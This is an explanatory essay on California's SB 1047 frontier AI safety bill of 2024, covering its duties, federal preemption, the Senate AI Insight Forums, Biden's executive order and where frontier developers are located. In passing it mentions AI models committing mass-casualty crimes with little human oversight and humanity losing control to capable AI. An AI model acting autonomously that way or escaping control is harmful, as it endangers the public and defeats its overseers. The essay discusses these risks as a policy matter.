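# Why California became the venue for frontier AI legislation in 2024

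## The 2024 bill and the division of power between Washington and the states

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the California legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The United States Congress had not passed a law imposing such duties.

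The dangers that Wiener and his colleagues had in mind extend beyond state borders. The opening findings in the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) name biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, along with weapons for cyberattack. The press release that announced the bill, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "serious dangers to public safety and national security". Americans usually look to the federal government for protection against such threats, yet the first bill of this type to reach the desk of a US president or governor seems to have been a state bill.

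California was not the first state to regulate AI, but on the comparison in Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), its legislature was the first to pass safety duties of the kind in SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* all called the measures "first-in-the-nation" without comparing the bill with what other states had done. Utah already required generative AI systems to disclose to consumers that they were synthetic, and Colorado required companies to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, under a law that Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, dates to May 2024. Both laws deal with the effects of AI systems on the people who encounter them, whereas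 SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies build the largest models and with harm on the scale of mass casualties.

### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 would have covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost above $100 million. Before training, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, and publish a written safety protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm": a weapon that caused mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, crimes on the same scale by a model acting with little human oversight, or something equally grave. The bill would have forbidden release if the risk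 of such harm was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General could have sued violators. Newsom vetoed the bill, so none of these duties took effect.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April 2024 hearing, gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples. The bill needed a test that a company could apply before training a model, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and Wiener chose the amount of computation. He told the committee that performance rises fairly predictably with the number of arithmetic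 operations used in training, and that the largest models so far had probably taken about 10^25. The bill's threshold was about ten times that estimate. The version before the committee had no minimum cost; lawmakers added the $100 million minimum later. At the time of the veto, ABC News reported that no model had reached the threshold, though some experts expected one to do so within a year.

The final text of the bill defined a "developer" as anyone who trained a covered model, wherever the company had its offices. It defined "critical infrastructure" as systems whose failure would do serious damage to security, health or safety "in the state", so the clause on cyberattacks required a connection to California. The clause on weapons did not, and its wording would have covered a mass-casualty attack in Ohio as well as one in Oakland.

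### Who may legislate on public safety

The US Constitution gives the federal government specific powers and leaves general authority to the states. Lawyers call a state's authority to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of its people the police power. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006), the Tenth Amendment reserves this power to the states, and the federal government has no general equivalent. Congress instead legislates on most subjects through its powers to tax and spend and to regulate interstate commerce.

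A state does not need federal permission to pass a public safety law, but the law must comply with the US Constitution and give way to valid federal law. The constitutional limits include the Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that restricts state laws burdening interstate trade even when Congress has not legislated.

This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, explains that Congress can displace state law expressly, through a clause in a statute. Courts can also find that Congress did so by implication if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room (as in nuclear safety), if a company cannot obey both laws at once, or if the state law obstructs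 what Congress was trying to achieve. Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. It can impose one national standard that no state may exceed, or it can set a minimum that overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in force, which is known as floor preemption.

When the intention of Congress is unclear, the Supreme Court has often presumed that a federal law does not override the states' historic police powers unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose" of Congress. The Congressional Research Service warns that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently and appears to have set it aside in fields where the federal government has long been active, such as shipping. People could disagree about whether the presumption would cover a bill on AI and biological weapons, since public safety is a traditional state responsibility and national security is not.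 But there was little basis for that dispute in 2024, because Congress had passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. There was therefore no express clause to displace SB 1047 and no federal scheme of duties for it to obstruct.

Wiener and his colleagues nevertheless wrote the bill to fit around federal action. Under the final text, the bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, though the Supremacy Clause would have produced the same result without that provision. Other provisions had more practical effect. The safety duties did not apply where they would strictly conflict with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and developers had to consider guidance from the federal government's U.S. AI Safety Institute. The bill's figure of 10^26 operations came from President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report to the federal government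 on models above that threshold.

Biden's executive order did not prevent California from legislating. An executive order is a written directive from the president, not an act of Congress. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, points out that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue one and that its legal effect varies. A valid order has the force of law, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing on presidential transitions, but Congress, a court or a later president can undo it. A president generally cannot preempt state law alone, as the Institute for Law & AI explained in a commentary on a later order about state AI laws. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, a briefing for Vermont legislators on that later order, noted that a federal regulation can displace state law where an executive order cannot do so directly.

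The law in 2024 left all fifty states a good deal of room to legislate on frontier AI, which helps explain how a state could take up the subject but not why that state was California.

### From ChatGPT to the veto

Before SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener published SB 294 in September 2023. It was an intent bill, which declares what the legislature means to do and leaves the detailed legal text for later. Lawmakers use intent bills to collect comments before they send a full bill through the ordinary process. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* described the main elements of what became SB 1047: safety testing of the most advanced models, disclosure to the state, liability for companies that failed to take precautions, and a public computing cluster for researchers.

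In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author. A sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes the bill and campaigns for it, whereas in Congress the sponsor is the member who introduces it. Wiener was the author of SB 1047, and its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on AI risk; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California, an economic policy organisation.

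In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made large AI models familiar to the public. Over the next 22 months the federal government and California took the following steps. The dates for SB 1047 come from Bustamante's summary of the bill's passage in a European legal bulletin and from LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a public tracker of legislation.

| Date | Washington | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
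| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | |
| September 2023 | Senators open the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings that runs until December | Newsom signs an executive order on generative AI; Wiener publishes SB 294 |
| October 2023 | Biden signs his executive order on AI | |
| November 2023 | | Newsom's administration reports on the benefits and harms of generative AI |
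| February 2024 | The Commerce Department launches a consortium on AI safety measurement | Wiener introduces SB 1047 on 7 February |
| August 2024 | | The Assembly passes the final text on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August |
| September 2024 | | The bill reaches Newsom on 9 September; he vetoes it on 29 September |

The federal steps listed are promises by companies, meetings, and executive branch actions, and none is a statute. California also began with an executive order, from Governor Newsom, but then moved on to legislation.

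Wiener published his outline in September 2023, the month the Senate forums opened and before Biden signed his executive order. At the time, his office described Congress as "currently weighing two proposals" on AI. Five months later, when the full bill appeared, his office wrote of "Congress paralyzed" and of an executive order whose future was in doubt. Press releases are advocacy, so the change in wording is limited evidence. Still, the plan for a California law came before the complaint of paralysis, which suggests that something besides congressional delay prompted the plan.

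### Why California acted, and whether it should have

Four compatible explanations for the choice of California recur in the debate. Congress had passed nothing, which left room for a state to act. Many of the leading developers worked in California, so its legislators had both an interest in the industry and some power over it. The state was used to writing technology law when Washington did not, as with SB 822, Wiener's own 2018 net neutrality law. California also had a senator who wanted to carry such a bill, organisations ready to sponsor it, and a legislature willing to pass it.

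The opposing view was that the matter belonged to Congress because the dangers and the industry were national. Kohler reports that OpenAI also favored federal action, arguing that a bill concerned with national security risks was better suited to the federal government than to a state. Governor Newsom disagreed, although he vetoed the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to its design but wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

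These arguments often conflate why California acted with whether it should have, and the two questions need different evidence. Dates, statements people made before the outcome was known, and comparisons with other states that had the same legal power but did not use it in this way all help explain why California acted. Whether it should have acted is a question about good government, and the Congressional Research Service sets out the standard positions on preemption. Supporters of preemption point to the benefits of uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents value experiment by the states and governments that are closer to the voters.

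The reasons SB 1047 was introduced do not settle whether a state should have passed it. Even if the inaction of Congress was the whole reason for the bill, fifty different state laws could still be worse than a few more years without any. And if the bill owed its existence to one ambitious senator and three well-organised sponsors, that would not show whether it would have made Californians or other Americans safer. According to Kohler, Wiener said he would welcome strong federal legislation that preempted his bill, so part of his disagreement with those who wanted Congress to act was about what a state should do in the meantime.

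## The view that Congress left a gap

In its February 2024 press release for SB 1047, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener argued that "with Congress paralyzed" California had an "indispensable role" in keeping AI safe. In a story carried that month by WUSF (2024), a Florida public radio station, Wiener said he would love to have one federal law on AI safety, but that Congress "has not even come close to passing such a law".

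This explanation assumes that Congress was making no progress on frontier models and that this is why Wiener acted. In 2023 the Senate gave AI more organised attention than most subjects receive, so "paralyzed" is not an obvious description of it.

### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, opened the process on 21 June 2023 with a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he called for AI policy built on security, accountability, "foundations" (by which he meant democratic institutions) and explainability, the ability of users to learn why a system gave a particular answer. He said innovation should be the "north star". He also spoke of the risk of "being unable to manage this technology altogether",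 and argued that companies might not adopt safeguards if their competitors did not have to. He asked who would fill the government's place if it did not step in, but did not mention state legislatures.

Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings, in which each senator asks questions for five minutes, were too slow for AI. He proposed AI Insight Forums that would do "years of work in a matter of months", after which the committees would write the bills. He had already formed a working group with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he expected the framework to lead to federal policy within "months", but in the speech itself he warned that "success is not guaranteed".

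The four senators moderated the nine forums behind closed doors on six days between September and December 2023. The table is based on the attendance lists and summaries that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published in May 2024.

| Date | Subject | Participants listed | Main point of agreement in the senators' summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 31 | Government should foster innovation and set guardrails |
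| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Federal research spending should reach at least $32 billion a year by fiscal year 2026 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | None unanimous; many urged employers to start training staff |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as health care and finance | 16 | Policymakers should protect and support US innovation |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | AI could significantly affect democratic institutions |
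| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | The effects of AI on privacy and social life need more study |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | The United States will help decide how copyright applies to AI |
| 6 December | Long-term and catastrophic risks | 17 | Risk assessment needs more research and standard baselines |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | The United States must stay ahead of its adversaries |

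The opening forum drew the most attention because its guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer told reporters outside that only government could put guardrails in place.

The eighth forum, on the morning of 6 December, came closest to the subject of SB 1047. Schumer allotted one hour to long-term risks and a second to possible solutions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum*, 2023). OpenAI sent its head of preparedness, and Anthropic sent one of its co-founders. The other attendees included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, senior computer scientists who had warned publicly about loss of control over AI; Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor; and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

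The guests disagreed sharply in their written statements. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. Omaar (2023), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argued in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that claims about developers "playing God" were misleading.

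In their summary the senators wrote that participants "varied substantially" in how much they worried about catastrophe. The guests agreed that the field needed more research, and several wanted the Senate to concentrate on harms that AI was already causing. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum*, said everyone could agree that AI had great promise and carried both immediate and long-term risks. He told reporters afterwards that the panel had been calmer than much of the public debate, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Neither the summary nor these remarks show agreement that the law should make developers test their models or hold back dangerous ones, the central duties in Wiener's bill. But two of the day's guests endorsed the bill, SB 1047, when it appeared two months later. They were Bengio and Jack Shanahan,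 a retired general who had attended the forum on national security.

After the last session, the working group turned to the committees. Rounds told reporters that he and his colleagues were looking at "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer promised to share next steps soon. At the end of the year, Axios reporters concluded that they were not much closer to knowing how Congress would handle AI than they had been six months earlier. Most participants they interviewed had found the meetings useful, but Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, said it was disappointing that the forums had led to little more than conversation. She added that disagreement among the big AI companies had been "paralyzing" for Congress.

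Rounds had expected to publish the group's conclusions as early as March 2024, but they came out in mid-May. In April, Axios reported, citing sources in and around Congress, that some senators were unhappy that they could not ask questions at the forums. Committee staff were impatient too. One staffer said that Congress was already "pretty educated" on AI and that the committees knew which parts of the problem they could tackle, but were still waiting for approval to proceed.

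### What the Senate roadmap asked for

The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. In its section on AI risks, which is about a page and a half long, they encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". They attached no penalty to this request, named no regulator to enforce it, and left the industry to set the standards.

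For the committees, the senators recommended a "capabilities-focused" approach, in which the rules for a system would depend on what it could do. They suggested that committees:

- work out which circumstances would justify requiring an evaluation before a model's release;
- explore "proxy metrics" for cases where tests could not yet measure a model's capabilities;
- consider whether developers needed clearer standards of liability for harm;
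- define artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most tasks, and estimate how likely and how dangerous it was;
- decide when a powerful AI system should be subject to export controls, or even be classified like nuclear weapons data.

These are serious questions about frontier models, and SB 1047 already had answers to the first three. It required an assessment before the release of any model above its threshold, used computing operations as the main proxy, and let the Attorney General sue. The senators listed questions of this kind for others to study. Even a quick federal law could not have affected any developer until fifteen months later, assuming Congress needed the rest of 2024 to pass it and companies had some months to comply.

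 That timetable is a guess, and a generous one, because the committees never produced such a law.

The bills the senators mentioned by name dealt with other matters: computing resources for researchers, prize competitions, workforce statistics, small-business loans and financial regulation.

The senators were more definite about money, though accounts of what they wanted differ. Lazzaro (2024), in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*, a Fortune newsletter, wrote that they wanted the government to start spending at least $32 billion a year on AI, plus defense spending. She quoted Schumer as calling the sum "surge emergency funding", which sounds like a single payment of new money. In the roadmap, the senators Gave the figure as an annual target, encouraging the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee to work towards "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation",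 a level proposed by an advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The target included existing spending, and the senators wanted emergency funds to make up the rest. They also supported more money for military AI but didn't name a sum.

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), published by the nonprofit Tech Policy Press, collected reactions to the Senate's AI roadmap. IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, while civil society groups almost uniformly criticized it. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the forums a "stalling tactic". Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared the roadmap to a treadmill.

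The charge of deliberate stalling is hard to prove, since Schumer had said from the start that committees would write the legislation. He defended the pace to the New York Times, in remarks that Lazzaro quoted, saying that AI was changing too quickly to regulate in a rush. Most of the critics wanted protection against biased hiring and tenant screening, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies, rather than a bill like SB 1047. Kak and West did call for rules requiring companies to show that their products were safe before release, which is closer to Wiener's approach. If the Senate had listened to most of the others, it might still have passed nothing on catastrophic risk.

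### Federal proposals for frontier developers

Some members of Congress did propose binding rules for frontier developers, and they went further than Wiener in wanting developers to obtain licences.

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. In July 2023 they heard from Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a hearing whose record Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*. On 8 September they released an outline, about a page long, that called for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models and for companies to face audits and lawsuits over harm. The two senators did not turn it into a comprehensive bill before that Congress ended.

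In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) published a framework for regulating AI. Like SB 1047, it addressed biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to notify a federal body before training such a model and get its approval before releasing it. The senators left open whether that body should be a new agency or part of an existing department. In December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, they and Maggie Hassan (D-New Hampshire) introduced a bill based on the framework, but it went no further.

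The Senate Commerce Committee got further with less demanding bills. In July 2024 it approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the U.S. AI Safety Institute in law and had it develop voluntary standards. The full Senate did not vote on the bill.

Congress therefore had workable, bipartisan ideas for frontier legislation, including one with much the same scope as Wiener's bill, but it had no way of getting any of them to a vote.

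### Why federal bills stalled

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before the Senate can vote on them. Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats, so a contested AI bill needed at least nine Republicans. It then had to pass the House, where Republicans held a narrow majority. The House had no speaker for three weeks in October 2023, during the Senate forums. House leaders set up their own AI task force in February 2024, and it reported that December. Even a bill that no senator openly opposed could fail in the House. In July 2024 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to let victims sue over sexual deepfakes, but the House never voted on it.

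Committee jurisdiction was another obstacle. The working group existed because AI, in the group's words, "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". Axios reported that Commerce, Intelligence, Homeland Security and Judiciary all had strong claims to the subject. One source complained that Schumer's group was "bogarting" their territory. Schumer hoped to repeat the success of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised semiconductor factories and had bipartisan support from the start. The reporters doubted that he could, because AI affected so many parts of life that each senator had a different priority.

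Congress also had less time to legislate because the whole House and a third of the Senate faced election in November 2024. Many in Congress hoped to settle a new proposal for a federal privacy law, released in April, as a basis for any AI bill. Unfinished bills would lapse when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

Disagreement about AI itself also mattered. Members of Congress had not decided whether to worry more about catastrophe or present harms, or how to treat models that anyone can download. California legislators faced the same disputes, but Wiener needed only a simple majority in each house, and TIME noted that his party held a supermajority in both.

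Members of the 118th Congress introduced well over a hundred bills on AI. Congress enacted some AI provisions, mainly about military use, through the annual defense authorisation acts. Three bills on AI in elections, which a Senate committee approved on the day the roadmap appeared, did not become law. During the debate over SB 1047, several House Democrats objected that Congress was acting. Committees were working on AI, but no bill that would have placed safety duties on frontier developers became law.

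### What Biden's executive order did and did not do

The executive branch had filled part of the gap. Biden's order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies on models above the threshold later adopted in SB 1047, and set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to provoke dangerous behavior. They also had to report any very large computing clusters they owned.

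The order required a developer whose tests gave alarming results to disclose them to the government, but not to fix the problem or delay release. SB 1047 would have added that requirement. Eric He's Politico article *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (2024) described the bill as broadly mirroring the order, which is right about its scope and threshold but understates this difference.

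Wiener's own objection was mainly about how long the order would last. In an interview for *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* (Albergotti, 2024), he gave Biden "enormous credit" and said he would not call federal efforts on AI a complete failure, as he did those on net neutrality and data privacy. But he said that an executive order "has its limits" and that without a statute nobody could be fully confident its standards were binding. He had reason to doubt the order would last, since Donald Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel it if he won the presidency, and Eric He reported in March that it faced an organised opposition campaign while legislation to write it into law had stalled. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

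### Whether California was reacting to Congress

Wiener unveiled SB 294, the outline of SB 1047, on 13 September 2023, the day of the first AI Insight Forum, so he could not have been responding to the failure of that process. His office announced that he would have a full bill ready in January, a schedule that did not depend on what the U.S. Senate did. His preparations may have started earlier. In a February 2024 interview, he told Albergotti that he and his staff had spent "nearly a year" meeting people about the bill. Taken literally, that puts the first meetings in the spring of 2023, before Schumer's speech in June. The remark is too loose to establish a date, but it is consistent with the rest of the record.

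Yet Wiener had already told TIME, on the eve of the first forum, that "in an ideal world" there would be a strong federal scheme, and that California had a history of acting when the federal government was too slow. His later complaint about a paralyzed Congress was a stronger version of a point he had made from the beginning. He also had a reason to move quickly that had little to do with Congress. He argued that lawmakers had let social media spread before they considered its risks, and he did not want them to repeat the mistake with AI.

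He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, three months before the Senate roadmap. The working group was still promising legislation then, so "paralyzed" was partly a prediction. California's deadline for new bills that year was 16 February, so a senator who waited for the roadmap in May would probably have lost a year, unless he could take over a bill already moving through the legislature.

Wiener's prediction that Congress would be slow turned out to be correct, and most California legislators could see this by the time they voted. The state Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May, six days after the roadmap, and the Assembly passed it in late August, when little of the congressional session remained. Federal inaction therefore explains the votes better than it explains the bill's origin, because Wiener started from an expectation that the roadmap later confirmed for his colleagues.

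The expectation alone would not have produced a bill, because legislators elsewhere drew the opposite conclusion from the same Congress. Lazzaro noted that what she called the most comprehensive state AI bill yet had collapsed the week before the roadmap appeared. The technology industry had opposed it, and some of the resistance came from people who thought the federal government should lead.

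## The view that the developers' location made California the natural place

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, endorsed SB 1047 on the day Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. In Wiener's press release, Hinton called for legislation "with real teeth" and said California was "a natural place for that to start", since AI had taken off there. Wiener had gone further five months earlier, telling TIME that so much AI innovation was happening in California that the state's rules would have "a global impact".

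Few companies could afford to train a frontier model, and most of the American ones were based in or near San Francisco. A single California statute could therefore change how they built models used all over the world, and no other government had to agree. This argument could appeal even to people who would have preferred a federal law, as it did to the Los Angeles Times editorial board. In *Why California should lead on AI regulation*, published in August 2024, the board wrote that the federal government would ideally lead, but that California had gone first on other technology laws "in particular because it's the home of Silicon Valley", and that SB 1047 could push the federal government to set its own standards.

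Whether the argument works depends on how much of the frontier was in California, and on what a legislature gains from having developers nearby.

### The claim about 35 of the top 50 companies

The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), which Newsom signed on 6 September 2023 to address generative AI, described the state as home to 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies. A week later, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener used the same figure in its announcement of SB 294 as evidence that an "overwhelming share" of progress in AI had occurred in California. Neither document gave a source. The State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) repeated the figure that November and linked to an Axios news story, *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* (2023).

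Axios counted 43 American companies on Forbes's annual AI 50 list. Of these, 35 were in California, four in New York, two in Texas and one in Massachusetts, and one operated remotely.

The AI 50 lists only private companies, so publicly traded ones such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were ineligible. Sequoia, the venture capital firm that helps to compile the list, says on its *AI 50* page that an algorithm picks "high-performing privately-held companies applying AI to real-world problems". The notes to Forbes' *2026 AI 50 List* (2026) add that valuation, revenue and fundraising count towards selection, and that companies outside North America have been eligible since 2023. The 2023 list included Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, according to The National CIO Review's *The AI Gold Rush*.

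The figure is good evidence that California led in AI start-ups, but it is of little use for understanding the companies Wiener wanted to regulate. Most of the start-ups on the list were never likely to train a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover, and several companies that might train one were ineligible for the list.

Newsom's order contained a second statistic, that San Francisco and San Jose accounted for a quarter of all AI patents, conference papers and companies "globally". This appears to come from *The geography of AI*, a study of the United States alone by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Muro, Jacobs and Liu (2023) explain in *Building AI cities* that the research covered 384 American metropolitan areas, and that San Francisco and San Jose had about a quarter of the AI papers, patents and companies in 2021. Wiener's office repeated the word "globally" and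 attributed the quarter to the whole state.

### Which developers were near the threshold

A more useful measure is the location of the companies that could plausibly have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, found 81 models estimated to have used more than 10^23 operations in training. American organisations had developed 43 of them, Chinese ones 19 and British ones six. The study gave no figures for individual US states, and its cut-off was a thousandth of the one in SB 1047. Rahman, Owen and You expected the largest models to pass 10^26 operations during 2024 if training runs kept growing fourfold each year.

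The table below lists developers that Epoch AI estimates had trained a model with at least 10^25 floating-point operations by April 2024. It also includes developers that Epoch AI later named as having enough hardware to train at that scale, and Amazon, which owned one of the largest cloud computing businesses. The figures for Amazon Titan and Megatron-Turing come from a separate Epoch AI dataset on training clusters.

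| Developer | Headquarters | Largest known run by April 2024 (operations) | Largest known run later in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | London; parent company in Mountain View, California | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | – |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | GPT-4 Turbo, 2.2 × 10^25 | GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25 |
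| Zhipu AI | Beijing | GLM-4, 1.2 × 10^25 | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | Paris | Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25 | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Dhahran, Saudi Arabia | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 | – |
| Inflection AI | Palo Alto, California | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 | – |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Llama 3 70B, just under 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Amazon | Seattle, Washington State | Titan, 4.8 × 10^24 | – |
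| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington State | Megatron-Turing NLG, with Nvidia, 8.6 × 10^23 | – |
| Nvidia | Santa Clara, California | Megatron-Turing NLG, with Microsoft, 8.6 × 10^23 | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 |
| xAI | San Francisco Bay Area | None known above 10^25 | Grok-2, 3.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | Beijing | None known above 10^25 | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 |

Seven of the 13 developers were Californian, counting Google DeepMind with its parent company. The only other American developers, Amazon and Microsoft, had their headquarters in another state. Californian companies had also trained probably the three largest models by the spring of 2024. The ranking is uncertain because Epoch AI often inferred the computing used to train a model from its test scores when the developer published too little to calculate it directly. When Epoch AI checked this method against known cases, it was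 wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The headquarters column oversimplifies a few companies. Google DeepMind had a large British operation, and Rahman and colleagues classed its models from after the 2023 merger of Google's AI teams as multinational. Microsoft had not trained a model near the frontier under its own name, but it supplied OpenAI's computing and hired much of Inflection's staff in March 2024. A company may also keep its computers far from its headquarters. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 was Grok-3, in February 2025, and xAI trained it in Memphis, Tennessee.

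None of these developers had crossed the bill's computing threshold when the legislature voted, but at least one may already have passed its $100 million training-cost minimum. Lazzaro (2024), in *U.S. tech companies dominate the generative AI boom*, reported a Stanford University estimate that Google had spent $191 million training Gemini Ultra. In July 2024, ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies* stated that no current model had reached $100 million. The disagreement would not have changed who had duties under the bill, since a model had to meet both tests.

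Hinton's remark therefore holds up better than the statistic about 35 companies. California had most of the American frontier developers and perhaps half of the world's. There were also serious developers in Beijing and Paris, but Californian legislators could not expect to influence them much.

### What a legislature gains from nearby developers

A state where frontier developers are based might have legal authority over them, access to expert advice, voters who work in their laboratories, and bargaining power because leaving would be costly for the companies.

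The developers' location mattered least for legal authority, because the bill's definition of a developer did not require an office in California. When opponents warned that companies would leave the state, Wiener answered that the bill would still apply to businesses that served Californians from headquarters elsewhere (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). On that reading, Microsoft in Redmond and Mistral in Paris would have had the same duties as OpenAI in San Francisco. Legislators in a state with no AI laboratories could have written the same definition, and New York, which had few frontier developers, later passed a frontier AI law.

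Location still made some of the bill easier to apply. SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported dangers at AI companies, and a state's power over employment is clearest when the employee works there. The Constitution limits how far a state may regulate conduct outside its borders, so California could regulate a company that trained models in the state with less legal risk than one that trained them in Tennessee. If a company used a powerful model only for its own research, it would not be selling the model to Californians, and the state would have had to rely on the company's presence in California. This mattered because the bill's duties would have begun before training did.

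Expert advice was easier to get in California, though it was available elsewhere. Wiener said he published SB 294 after consulting "a broad array of experts in industry and academia". He consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Its founder, Paul Christiano, argued that laboratories could cut most of the risk by looking for early signs of dangerous capabilities. The bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, drew on a proposal from Stanford. Yet the two most famous scientists to endorse SB 1047, Hinton and Bengio, worked in Toronto and Montreal, and the US Senate had called on many of the same people for its forums. Not all local experts agreed with Wiener. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem".

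Access to expert advice is also different from the capacity to regulate. In the February 2024 press release, Wiener's office said that "no state is better equipped" to do this. Wiener had been more cautious when he published his outline, telling TIME that he did not think any agency could implement the law "tomorrow" and that the state might have to create one or expand an existing one. California had the people who understood frontier models, but most of them worked for companies and universities.

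Wiener represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic had their offices, so his constituents included many people who built these systems. He could hear their worries informally, which may help to explain how a state senator came to care about frontier models in early 2023. It is harder to say that they pushed him towards regulation, because the city also had investors and company founders who wanted him to leave the industry alone, and Axios counted 20 of the best-funded AI companies there.

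### Whether the California effect applies to training a model

Wiener's claim of global impact resembles an older idea, which the political scientist David Vogel named the California effect after the state's limits on car exhaust. National companies sometimes follow California's stricter rules everywhere because they cannot give up its market.

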